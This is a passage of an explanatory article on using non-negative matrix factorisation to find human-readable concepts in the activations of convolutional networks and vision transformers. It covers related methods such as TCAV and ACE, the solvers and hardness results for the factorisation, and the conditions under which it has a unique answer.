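# Non-negative matrix factorisation of vision-model activations to extract human-readable concepts

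## What a vision model's activations are, and what counts as a concept

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) of activations is a method for describing what an image-recognition network has learned, in parts that a person can name. Such a network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns the pixels of a photograph into a label. NMF rewrites a large table of these numbers as sums of a few parts, using no negative numbers. People can often tell what a part stands for, such as a wheel, sky or a dog's ear, by looking at the images in which it is large. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have applied the method to convolutional networks since 2018 and more recently to vision transformers. The two kinds of network arrange their activations differently, and transformers produce negative activations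 where the usual convolutional networks do not.

### Convolutional networks

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters over that grid. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford computer-vision lecture, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) use the example of a 32 by 32 pixel image and a filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high. At each position, the filter covers 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 numbers. The layer multiplies each of them by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get one number. The filter fits in 28 places across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 by 28 grid. Six filters produce six such grids, which stack into one grid with six numbers in each cell. Each cell is a position, its six numbers are the activation vector at that position, and each coordinate of the vector is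 a channel. The next layer takes this grid as its input.

One more operation follows each filter. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the activation at a position in one channel as

max(w · x, 0)

where x holds the numbers under the filter and w holds the filter's weights. Taking the larger of the result and zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A large activation means that the image under the filter matches it well. A slight mismatch and a violent one both come out as zero. After a ReLU there are no negative values left, and an activation vector becomes a list of amounts, which is the form of data that NMF requires.

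A common test case is ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its input to its output. The sum could contain negative numbers, but the network then applies a ReLU, so every block ends with non-negative activations. ResNet-50 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a final grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels, or about 100,000 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article on ways to inspect image classifiers, depicts such a layer as a cube in which two sides are the height and width of the image and the third is the list of channels.

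The region of the image that can affect a position is called its receptive field. In early layers this is roughly a small square, and it grows with every layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size for common architectures, and the table in their *receptive field* code library gives 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the usual input. A position in the last grid can therefore, in principle, draw on most or all of the picture. However, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence falls off like a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical region, so a position mostly reflects its own neighbourhood, with some context from further away.

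To get from the final grid to a label, ResNet-50 averages its 49 activation vectors into one vector of 2,048 numbers and applies a single linear layer, which produces a score for each of 1,000 classes. The averaging step is global average pooling, which Lin and colleagues had proposed as a replacement for the large fully connected layers that earlier networks ended with. It discards the arrangement of the positions, but it has a convenient property. Write a_p for the activation vector at position p, P for the number of positions, and v for the weights of one class. Leaving out a constant, the score of that class is

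v · (1/P) Σ_p a_p = (1/P) Σ_p (v · a_p)

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, drew these terms as a heatmap over the image and called it a class activation map. For the class "barbell", the map highlights the plates, although the network was trained only on image labels, without object locations.

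### Vision transformers

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and according to Li and colleagues, transformers have since taken over. The standard design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Its vision transformer cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares. A learned linear map turns each square's pixels into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" model), and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position. The result is called a patch token. The model also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, which is an extra vector that starts out identical for every image and doesn't correspond to any square.

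These 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model. Each layer begins with attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. For every pair of tokens, the layer computes a similarity score from learned projections of the two. It converts each token's scores into weights that sum to one, then gives that token a weighted sum of the projected vectors from all the tokens. Attention can therefore move information from one corner of the image to the other in a single layer, whereas a convolution combines only neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in trained models some attention heads (the parallel copies of the operation within a layer) spread their weight over most of the image even in the lowest layers, and that most heads did so in the second half of the network. So a patch token still corresponds to its square, but by the later layers it may also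 contain information about other parts of the image.

After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Attention and this network each add their output to the token's existing vector, as in a ResNet block but without a ReLU after the addition. A token's coordinates can therefore be negative, so standard NMF cannot be applied to them directly.

The standard vision transformer also differs from a ResNet in its final step. Its classifier takes only the class token from the last layer, which has gathered information from the patch tokens through attention. The last layer's patch tokens don't enter the score. This is more a convention than a necessity. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens, as a ResNet averages its positions. They got very poor results at first because of the learning rate, but once they changed it, the two methods worked about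 equally well.

### From heatmaps to concepts

Class activation maps belong to a large family of heatmaps, often called saliency maps, that colour each part of an image by its effect on the output. Many existed by 2018, but they show only which locations matter. In an example from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". A heatmap marks the region responsible for the label but doesn't show what about it resembled a shovel. The paper's concept-based analysis points to two things, which it names "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in training pictures of people with shovels.

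Each heatmap also covers only one image, so a person who wants to know whether ears matter for the class "cat" in general has to look through many maps and form an impression, which may be wrong. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how reliably the caption matched the content. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed roughly whether each network depended on the caption or on the rest of the image. When they showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important each of the two had been, the maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only two kinds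 of saliency map and three classes, but its results are discouraging for heatmaps.

Researchers instead wanted explanations that hold across many images and use units like "stripes" or "wheel". They call such a unit a concept, but nobody has defined the word very well. Schwalbe (2022), in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, takes a semantic concept to be any notion that natural language can describe, and a concept vector to be its counterpart inside the network. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, concede that "a precise definition of a concept is not easy" and list desirable properties instead: examples of a concept should mean something to people and resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should matter for the network's prediction.

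Most of this research treats a concept as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of channels. Each sample has a score for how much of that direction its activations contain. To show the concept to a person, researchers display the images or pieces of images that score highest. The definition does not require that the person can name what they see, such as "wheel", or that the network's output depends on the direction. A single channel is also a direction, so one could try to explain a network channel by channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues against this mainly because a layer has hundreds of channels, many of them rise and fall together, and a few groups would be easier for a person to understand.

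### TCAV and ACE

Kim and colleagues proposed the first widely used way of finding such directions, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user starts with a concept in mind, say "striped", and collects pictures that show it, plus a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations at one layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector. (TCAV strings the whole layer out into one long list, so its vector has an entry for every channel at every position. A concept vector from NMF usually has one entry per channel.)

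To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", TCAV moves each zebra picture's activations a tiny step along the concept vector and checks whether the zebra score goes up. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it does. Any two sets of pictures yield some vector, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This removed, for example, a spuriously high score for "dotted" in zebras.

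The results were often sensible (red for fire engines, stripes for zebras) and sometimes uncomfortable, as when "female" proved highly relevant to the class "apron". In the caption experiment, the scores tracked the approximate truth closely, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask the 50 participants to interpret TCAV scores, so TCAV and heatmaps weren't tested in quite the same way. They also sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept vector and found that the closest were pinstripes.

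TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected labelled examples for, and a network may depend on others. Ghorbani and colleagues built Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE) to find concepts and their examples automatically. ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments of similar colour and texture, at three levels of fineness: 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. It resizes each segment to the network's input size, pads it with grey, and passes it through the network separately. The k-means algorithm then groups the segments into 25 clusters, assigning each to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its activations. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops clusters that are too small or come from only a few images. The remaining clusters are the concepts, which ACE ranks by importance using TCAV scores.

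On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this revealed concepts that a TCAV user might well have missed. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

Two tests of ACE's concepts each involved 30 people. In one test, participants picked the odd one out of six images, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. In the other, they described a cluster in one word, and on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it. So people agree much more readily on which segments belong together than on what to call them, and the same gap is likely to affect any method that leaves the naming to the viewer.

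Some of that coherence comes from discarding segments. Fifty images with 145 segments each make 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000, so ACE discards at least 86% of them. Fel and colleagues name this loss as one of the method's problems. Another is that a segment can belong to only one cluster. A segment that shows a tyre against asphalt must be assigned to one or the other, although its activations presumably reflect both. NMF removes this restriction by giving every sample an amount of each concept. ACE can also split what a person would call one concept. It returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate clusters with similar importance, and Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network really represents them differently.

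### Three things called a "patch"

Fel and colleagues also object that the grey padding ACE puts around a segment can itself alter the activations. They instead cut rectangles from the images and enlarge them to full size. Much of the literature would call such a rectangle a patch, but the term is confusing because it has at least three meanings.

Lin and colleagues use "patch" for the region of the input under a filter, and Schwalbe likewise describes the units of a convolutional layer as corresponding to patches of the input. Each such patch corresponds to a position in the network, which in ResNet-50's last grid is one of 49 cells. Zhou and colleagues use "patches" for overlapping pieces of an image that earlier researchers had fed to a network one after another. "Crop" is a better name for these pieces. For Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a patch is one of the 16 by 16 pixel squares that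 the image is divided into, and the vector that the transformer carries for it is a patch token.

Positions, crops and patch tokens differ in which parts of the image can influence their vectors. The network computes the vector at a position while processing the whole image, so the surroundings affect it to some degree. A crop goes through the network by itself, so nothing outside its borders can affect the result. It produces its own 7 by 7 grid, which has to be averaged or otherwise condensed into a single vector. A patch token has a place on a grid, as a position does, but attention may have added information from anywhere in the image. If a factorisation of crops finds a concept that looks like "grass", the evidence must have been inside the crop, whereas with positions or patch tokens, part of it could have come from a cow standing next to the grass.

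## How non-negative matrix factorisation works

Paatero and Tapper (1994) proposed the method in *Positive matrix factorization*, more than two decades before it was used on neural networks. They designed it mainly for environmental data, where one row of a table might hold the concentrations of many chemicals in one sample of air. An analyst wants to explain the rows as mixtures of a few pollution sources, and no source can contribute a negative amount. Sapper (2025), in *Positive matrix factorization of large error-weighted mass spectrometry datasets*, points out that the factors from the usual tool, the singular value decomposition (SVD), contain negative values, which are hard to read as concentrations. Paatero and Tapper required both the sources and their amounts to be non-negative. They also divided each error by the known uncertainty of that measurement, so that unreliable measurements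 counted for less.

Interest in the method grew after a 1999 article by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, according to *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014). Lee and Seung factorised 2,429 greyscale photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, into 49 basis images. Many of these looked like eyes, noses, moustaches and lips, although the algorithm had no information about facial features. The photographs showed aligned, frontal faces, so a given pixel nearly always fell on the same feature. Images don't need to be aligned this way when their activations are factorised, because a channel of a convolutional layer responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the image.

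For activations, let A be a table with n rows (samples) and d columns (channels). The user chooses a number of concepts k, and NMF looks for a table of coefficients U, with n rows and k columns, and a table of concept vectors W, with k rows and d columns, that

minimise ‖A − UW‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of all squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm). Row by row, this amounts to

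a_i ≈ u_i1 w_1 + u_i2 w_2 + … + u_ik w_k

so each sample is a sum of the same k concept vectors in its own amounts. Every entry of A counts equally here, without Paatero and Tapper's weights. With the faces, 49 basis images and their coefficients come to about 137,000 numbers, which stand in for 877,000 pixel values. Gillis calls the choice of k "rather tricky". People try several values and keep the most useful, or look at how fast the singular values of A fall off, or rely on an expert's guess.

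### A four-row example

Take a layer with three channels and two concepts, w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 3, 1). The third channel responds to both. Four samples contain the concepts in different amounts:

| Sample | Coefficients (row of U) | Activations (row of A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 3, 2) |
| 4 | (2, 0) | (4, 0, 2) |

If w₁ were "wheel" and w₂ "sky", sample 3 would contain both and sample 4 would contain twice as much wheel as sample 1. NMF starts from the right-hand column and k = 2, and has to recover everything else.

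K-means, the clustering algorithm in ACE, also fits the form UW, but each row of U must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The best two clusters here are samples 1 and 4, with centre (3, 0, 1.5), and samples 2 and 3, with centre (1, 3, 1.5). The squared error is 5, whereas NMF can reach zero. Sample 3 contains as much wheel as sample 1, but k-means must assign it to a single cluster and puts it in the sky cluster, whose centre therefore includes some wheel. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, still describe the concept vectors from NMF as cluster centres, which is reasonable as long as one concept dominates most samples.

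Principal component analysis (PCA) goes to the other extreme and allows coefficients and directions of either sign. It normally begins by subtracting the average row. Collins and colleagues write it without that step, and then it amounts to an SVD that keeps only the k strongest directions. No other choice of k directions gives a smaller squared error, so NMF can at best match it. For the four samples, two directions are enough for an error of zero. They are roughly

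(0.73, 0.46, 0.51) and (0.54, −0.84, −0.01)

The first PCA direction is a blend of wheel and sky, and the second is a contrast between them, positive for wheel and negative for sky. PCA reconstructs sample 1 as 1.97 times the first plus 1.06 times the second. In channel 2 these contribute +0.90 and −0.90, which cancel to the correct value of zero. PCA therefore represents a sample with no sky by adding sky and subtracting it again. This is fine for compression, but neither direction corresponds to anything a person could point to in the picture.

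### Why adding tends to produce parts

NMF can add basis images together but can't subtract them. If one of the 49 basis images were a complete face with a moustache, using it to reconstruct a clean-shaven man's face would add a moustache that no other basis image could remove. A basis image is therefore only useful if everything in it tends to appear together, and since 49 basis images have to represent 2,429 faces, each one should also be reusable. Small features that many faces share meet both requirements.

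At a solution, each entry of U and W is either zero or at a value where a small change in either direction wouldn't reduce the error. Many entries would be negative without the constraint, which keeps them at zero, so both tables tend to contain many zeros. Fel and colleagues give this as a reason to use NMF on activations, because zeros in W help to keep the concepts distinct and zeros in U mean that a few concepts can describe a sample. Gillis mentions that if a new photograph shows someone in sunglasses, the NMF parts for the mouth and moustache still fit, whereas every direction in PCA involves the whole face.

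Non-negativity doesn't guarantee that the concept vectors will represent parts. With k = 1, the only concept vector has to be some kind of average of all the data. Gillis reports that plain NMF usually does poorly on satellite images with many wavelength bands, where the aim is to separate materials such as grass and road. Most pixels contain only a few materials, so U should be sparse. Non-negativity alone doesn't make it sparse enough, so people add an explicit sparsity penalty.

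### Computing the factors

Solving for U and W is hard because both are unknown and they are multiplied together. Suppose the table has a single entry, 1, and k = 1, so we need u and w with uw = 1. Both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are exact solutions, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56. Because the error is higher between the two solutions than at either one, the error surface is not convex, and methods that go downhill can end up in different places depending on where they start. If either factor is held fixed, however, the problem is convex in the other, and going downhill leads to the best answer for that factor.

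Almost all solvers use this. They start from some non-negative U and W, often random ones, improve U with W fixed, then improve W with U fixed, and repeat. If each step goes all the way to the best answer, the method is alternating non-negative least squares. Finding the best U for a fixed W splits into a separate small problem for every sample:

minimise ‖a_i − u_i W‖² subject to u_i ≥ 0

This is non-negative least squares, with only k unknowns. The other half of the cycle splits in the same way by channel.

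The coefficients for a new sample, one that was not in A, come from solving this small problem once with W unchanged. Fel and colleagues use this to score whole images on concepts learned from crops. Suppose a new image has activations (4, 0, 0) in the three-channel layer. Ordinary least squares would assign it 1.63 of wheel and −0.16 of sky, because subtracting a little sky cancels some of the unwanted activation that wheel adds to channel 3. With the non-negativity constraint, sky gets zero and wheel gets 1.60. Replacing the negative coefficient with zero is not quite enough, since the other coefficient also changes. The reconstruction is (3.2, 0, 1.6), which is far from the original activations. The sample contains something that the two concepts can't express, and its coefficients alone don't show this.

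Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simpler scheme that takes a partial step each time:

U ← U ∘ (A Wᵀ) / (U W Wᵀ)

W ← W ∘ (Uᵀ A) / (Uᵀ U W)

Here ∘ and the division work entry by entry, and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a table. For one sample and one concept, the numerator measures how strongly the concept vector matches the real activations, and the denominator measures how strongly it matches the current reconstruction. If the ratio is above one, the reconstruction contains too little of the concept, and the coefficient grows. The update only multiplies non-negative numbers by non-negative numbers, so the results stay non-negative without a separate step to enforce the constraint.

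For sample 3, (2, 3, 2), suppose we have the correct W but start with a wrong guess of (2, 1) for the coefficients. The numerators are 6 and 11, and the denominators are 11 and 12, so the new coefficients are 2 × 6/11 = 1.09 and 1 × 11/12 = 0.92. The squared error falls from 5 to 0.10. A second update reduces it to 0.006 as the coefficients approach their true values, (1, 1).

Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error. At each step, they construct a simpler function that is never below the error and equals it at the current point. The update moves to the minimum of this function, where the true error can't be higher than before. The updates are also a form of gradient descent with a set step size for each entry, so the user doesn't have to tune one. They consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors. Collins and colleagues factorised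 the activations of more than 6,000 images at once with k = 5, in under a millisecond per image.

Gillis shows that the updates don't always lead to a local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change can improve, although Lee and Seung concluded that they do. The updates multiply each entry by a factor, so an entry that reaches zero stays there even if increasing it would reduce the error. Simple remedies are to keep every entry above a tiny positive number or to reset zeros that get stuck.

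### Why no solver guarantees the best answer

Even a solver without this flaw only guarantees a point where the error is locally flat, and there may be a much better solution elsewhere. *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (Vavasis, 2007) proved that finding an exact factorisation, or showing that none exists, is NP-hard. A method that did this in time polynomial in the size of the table would also give polynomial-time solutions to many other problems that are widely believed to have none.

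Vavasis's proof restates NMF as a geometry problem that uses only the direction of each activation vector. With three concepts, the samples become points in a polygon whose edges mark where some channel reaches zero. An exact factorisation is a triangle that contains all the points and stays inside the polygon, and its corners are the concept vectors. In one of his constructions, the polygon is a square containing four points, and exactly two triangles fit, each the mirror image of the other. He linked many of these two-way choices together, in higher dimensions, to represent the true-or-false variables of a logic puzzle. Anyone who could always find the simplex (the higher-dimensional version of the triangle) could solve the puzzle.

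For two concepts, the polygon shrinks to a line segment, whose two ends can always serve as the concepts. So if the rows of A lie exactly in a plane, as in the four-row example, an exact two-concept factorisation exists and is easy to find. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gave a polynomial-time method for exact factorisation with any fixed k. Later work reduced the running time to about nd raised to the power k², but this is still far too slow in practice. A table with 100 million entries and ten concepts would take something like 10 to the power 800 steps.

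Real activations never lie exactly in a plane, and the best approximation is harder to find than an exact solution. Finding it is easy for k = 1, because the strongest direction of the SVD of a non-negative table can always be taken as non-negative. For k = 2 the question was open until this autumn, when Vandaele (2026) proved in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the problem is NP-hard. The proof turns any network of points and links into a table whose smallest possible error determines the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. Finding that group is a classic NP-hard problem. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness a few weeks earlier, in September 2026. Vandaele's proof also shows that the difficulty doesn't come from extremely large entries in the table. The problem is easy when the best two-direction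 approximation from the SVD has no negative entries, because it is then also the best NMF approximation.

If A itself contains negative numbers and the two factors may not, even k = 1 is NP-hard. (Semi-NMF, which leaves W free to be negative, is a different problem.)

These results all concern the worst case. Arora and colleagues refer to "overwhelming empirical evidence" that ordinary solvers find good enough factorisations, and nobody has shown that activations resemble Vandaele's tables. But users have no guarantee that a converged run has found the best factorisation. The only practical way to tell whether a different starting point would have led to a lower error and different concepts is to try some. How much the concepts vary between runs has to be measured.

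### When there is only one answer

Suppose the solver does find the lowest possible error. There could still be several factorisations that reach it, and they might suggest different concepts.

The factorisation never determines the order of the concepts or the scale of each concept vector. Multiplying a concept vector by ten and dividing its coefficients by ten leaves UW unchanged. In the example, a coefficient of 1 for (2, 0, 1) and a coefficient of 0.1 for (20, 0, 10) describe the same amount of wheel. The ambiguity in scale is harmless as long as nobody compares raw coefficients between concepts.

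Apart from order and scale, the four-row example has only one exact solution with two concepts. Suppose some other pair of non-negative vectors also reproduces all four rows. The rows span a plane, so both vectors must lie in it, and every vector in that plane has the form

a w₁ + b w₂ = (2a, 3b, a + b)

If none of these three numbers is negative, then neither a nor b is, so any candidate is a non-negative mixture of wheel and sky. Sample 1 has a zero in channel 2. A sum without subtraction can only give zero there if every vector in it has b = 0, so one of the candidates must be a multiple of w₁. Sample 2 has a zero in channel 1, so by the same reasoning the other candidate must be a multiple of w₂.

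The argument relies on each concept having a channel of its own and on some samples containing one concept without the other. It fails without such samples. If the data consisted only of sample 3, (2, 3, 2), and a new sample with coefficients (2, 1) and activations (4, 3, 3), the original concept vectors would still fit perfectly. But so would the two samples themselves, used as concept vectors, and so would any pair in between. The data would then give no reason to prefer wheel and sky over two different mixtures of them.

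With three or more concepts, pure samples are no longer enough to guarantee a unique factorisation. A small example from Gillis, transposed so that rows are samples, has the rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One exact solution uses the first three rows as the concept vectors, and the fourth sample is then half of each. Another has one concept vector per channel: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each of the first three samples is a single concept in the first solution and a combination of two in the second. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that the set of exact factorisations of a table can be arbitrarily complicated.

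*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) gives conditions that rule this out. The samples form a cloud of points inside a cone whose edges are the concept vectors, and the cone must fit inside the region where no channel is negative. If the cloud touches none of that region's boundaries, there is room to widen or narrow the cone, so the solution isn't unique. The paper's theorem concerns images made of parts, where each part has a pixel that no other part uses and the images include every combination of parts. Instead of every combination, the proof needs only k − 1 samples for each concept that lack it and aren't mixtures of one another. With two concepts, this means one pure sample of each, as in the four-row example. In Gillis's example, the solution with separate channels would need two samples without the first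 concept, but there is only one.

They tested this on 256 drawings of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. No drawing shows a limb on its own, so there are no pure samples, but every limb position is absent from most drawings. Lee and Seung's code recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of them included faint copies of the torso. The torso breaks the conditions because it is in every drawing. Each drawing also contains exactly one position of the left arm, for example, so attaching the torso to all four positions of that arm reproduces the drawings just as well as treating it as a separate part. The same could easily happen with photographs. If nearly every picture of a boat contains water, NMF may attach some of the water to other concepts with little or no increase in error.

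Arora and colleagues showed that a related condition also removes the computational difficulty. If every concept has at least one pure sample, an algorithm can find those samples and use them to compute a factorisation in polynomial time, even for large k. The algorithm tolerates some noise, so the samples can be nearly pure. The roles of samples and channels can be swapped, so the method also works if each concept has a channel exclusive to it.

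It is unclear how far activations meet the conditions for a unique factorisation. A ReLU produces many exact zeros, which helps. Averaging over positions removes many of these zeros, since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, so averaged activations are probably less likely to have a unique factorisation than activations at single positions. The uniqueness theorems also assume an exact factorisation, which real activations don't have for small k.

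### Choosing by volume

If several factorisations fit equally well, a common way to choose among them is to minimise the volume of the shape whose corners are the origin and the k concept vectors, which is √det(WWᵀ) / k!. Longer vectors give a larger volume, so one must also fix the scale, for instance by making the entries of each concept vector sum to one. This method, called minimum-volume NMF, finds the concept vectors that enclose the samples most tightly.

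Qi, Chen and van der Heijden (2026), in *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors*, instead propose moving the concept vectors as far apart as non-negativity allows. For the two mixed samples above, (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3), minimum volume takes the samples themselves as concepts, with a volume (here an area) of 0.05, while maximum volume returns wheel and sky, with an area of 0.29. Both solutions have zero error.

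Each rule has its own condition for a unique answer. Minimum volume needs the samples to be well spread out. With three concepts, each sample's proportions can be plotted as a point in a triangle with a pure concept at each corner. The region that the samples span must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and a further technical condition excludes borderline cases. This is weaker than requiring pure samples, but every concept must still be absent from some samples. For maximum volume, Qi and colleagues prove uniqueness if the channels, instead of the samples, are spread out in this way. Every concept must then leave at least k − 1 channels at zero, but every sample can be a mixture of all the concepts.

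One test used simulated sediments mixed from four known grain-size distributions, with no coefficient exactly zero. The first component from minimum-volume factorisation was about 92% the correct one, with 5% and 3% of two others mixed in. Maximum-volume factorisation gave components closer to the truth. On the same 2,429 faces used in 1999, maximum volume also gave sparser basis images, with more distinct versions of eyes and noses.

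The tests somewhat favour the new rule, because Qi and colleagues built three of their simulated datasets so that the true components satisfied its condition. The faces have no known correct answer. They didn't test the rule on network activations, where it's unclear whether maximum or minimum volume would work better. If "dog" and "cat" share many channels, maximum volume will tend to separate them more than the network does. Minimum volume will return mixtures as concepts if every image of a class mixes the same few things.

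## 2018: factorising every position of a convolutional network

Factorising activations requires choosing what each row of the matrix represents. In a convolutional network, the obvious choice is to give every position its own row, as two works did in 2018. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues factorised the activations from one image at a time, to make a layer simple enough for a person to take in. Collins and colleagues factorised the activations from sets of images together, to find parts that recur across images.

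They weren't quite the first. Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, had already applied NMF to the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, an older and simpler network than ResNet-50. They factorised each image separately, with added penalties that favour small and sparse factors, and five to seven components met their target of 95% of the variation in the activations. However, they used the components only to choose regions of the image to cut out. They averaged the network's activations over each crop, and a separate clustering algorithm then grouped the crops into wheels, hats, construction cranes and so on. (Factorising averaged crops, instead of clustering them, came in 2022.)

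### Groups of neurons in a single image

Olah and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose individual neurons seemed to them unusually meaningful. A neuron here is one channel at one position, so a layer has tens of thousands of them. The researchers flattened one layer's activations for one image into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then used NMF to factorise the table into a handful of concepts, which they call neuron groups. Each group consists of a column of U, which gives its amount at each position, and the matching row of W, which gives its mixture of channels.

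Each group gets a colour. Its column of U becomes a map in that colour, laid out like the image, and its row of W becomes an icon. An optimiser makes the icon by adjusting the pixels of a synthetic picture until it strongly activates the mixture of channels in that row. Olah and colleagues preferred icons to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which respond to ears of different droopiness or length.

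They also estimated how much each group affects the score of a class. At position p, group j contributes u_pj w_j to the activations. Let g_p be the gradient of the class score at that position, meaning the rate at which the score rises as each channel there increases. The estimated effect of the group is

Σ_p u_pj (w_j · g_p)

In one example, they split a photograph of a dog and a cat into six groups. Two groups each raised the score for "Labrador retriever" by an estimated 3.7 or 3.8 and slightly lowered the score for "tiger cat". Another lowered the Labrador score by 2.1 and raised the cat score by 0.8.

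In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, this estimate is exact for the last grid. The gradient at each of the P positions is then v/P, where v holds the weights of the class, so a group's effect is v · w_j times its average coefficient. The layer in the dog and cat example comes earlier, and the layers after it don't respond linearly, so removing a group altogether could change the score by quite a different amount than estimated. Olah and colleagues thought that none of the available ways to estimate such effects was quite right, although in their experience the estimates were more consistent for high-level features than for pixels.

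The factorisation finds groups that reproduce the activations without using the class scores, and the groups' effects on those scores are estimated afterwards. Olah and colleagues noted that one could instead factorise the gradients, to find groups that would change the output, or the estimated effects, to find groups that caused it. Both can be negative, so plain NMF can't be applied to them directly. They also tried to align the groups in one layer with those in another. They split each activation into several entries, one for each group in the other layer, in proportion to its estimated effect on that group. A channel that contributes to different groups in different parts of the image can then be divided between them. They weren't confident that this was the best method.

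The evidence that neuron groups are meaningful is thin. Olah and colleagues reported that groups from NMF seemed more independent and easier to interpret than groups from factorisations without the non-negativity constraint, but this was their own impression, which they didn't test on other people. The groups also apply to only one image. Six mixtures of channels that work for a picture of a dog and a cat won't necessarily suit a picture of flowers, so each new image needs a new factorisation. If two images each produce a group that looks like "ear", the method doesn't establish that the two groups represent the same concept.

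### Deep Feature Factorization

Collins and colleagues avoided this problem by stacking the positions of many images in one table. They named the method Deep Feature Factorization (DFF). Suppose a user wants three concepts from five photographs of the Taj Mahal, each 224 by 224 pixels, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-19. That layer has 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels.

1. Flatten each image's grid into 196 rows of 512 numbers, and stack the five blocks. A then has 980 rows.
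2. Factorise A with k = 3. U has 980 rows and 3 columns, and W has 3 rows and 512 columns.
3. Cut each column of U into five pieces of 196 coefficients, and reshape each piece into a 14 by 14 grid. This gives one heatmap per concept per image.
4. Enlarge the heatmaps to the size of the photographs, filling in the values between grid cells by interpolation.

All five photographs share the same three concept vectors. If the first column of U is large on the dome in two pictures, the activations there contain the same mixture of channels, and giving each concept its own colour makes the match visible. Collins and Süsstrunk summarised U as "where" and W as "what" in a follow-up, *Deep Feature Factorization for Content-Based Image Retrieval and Localization*. The images can differ in size, since a larger image only adds rows.

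Unlike class activation maps, these heatmaps aren't tied to particular classes, so DFF can mark pyramids or the Taj Mahal in images even if the network has no class label for either.

*Motion-supervised Co-Part Segmentation* (2020) is among the later works that objected to the stacking, on the grounds that DFF has to factorise training and test images together and so can't handle a single new image. That is true of the procedure as Collins and colleagues ran it, but NMF can handle a new image if W is kept fixed. Non-negative least squares then gives the coefficients at every position, and they reshape into heatmaps in the same way.

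### Shuffling the rows

The factorisation doesn't use the arrangement of the positions. Let Π be a table that reorders rows. Then

‖ΠA − (ΠU)W‖ = ‖A − UW‖

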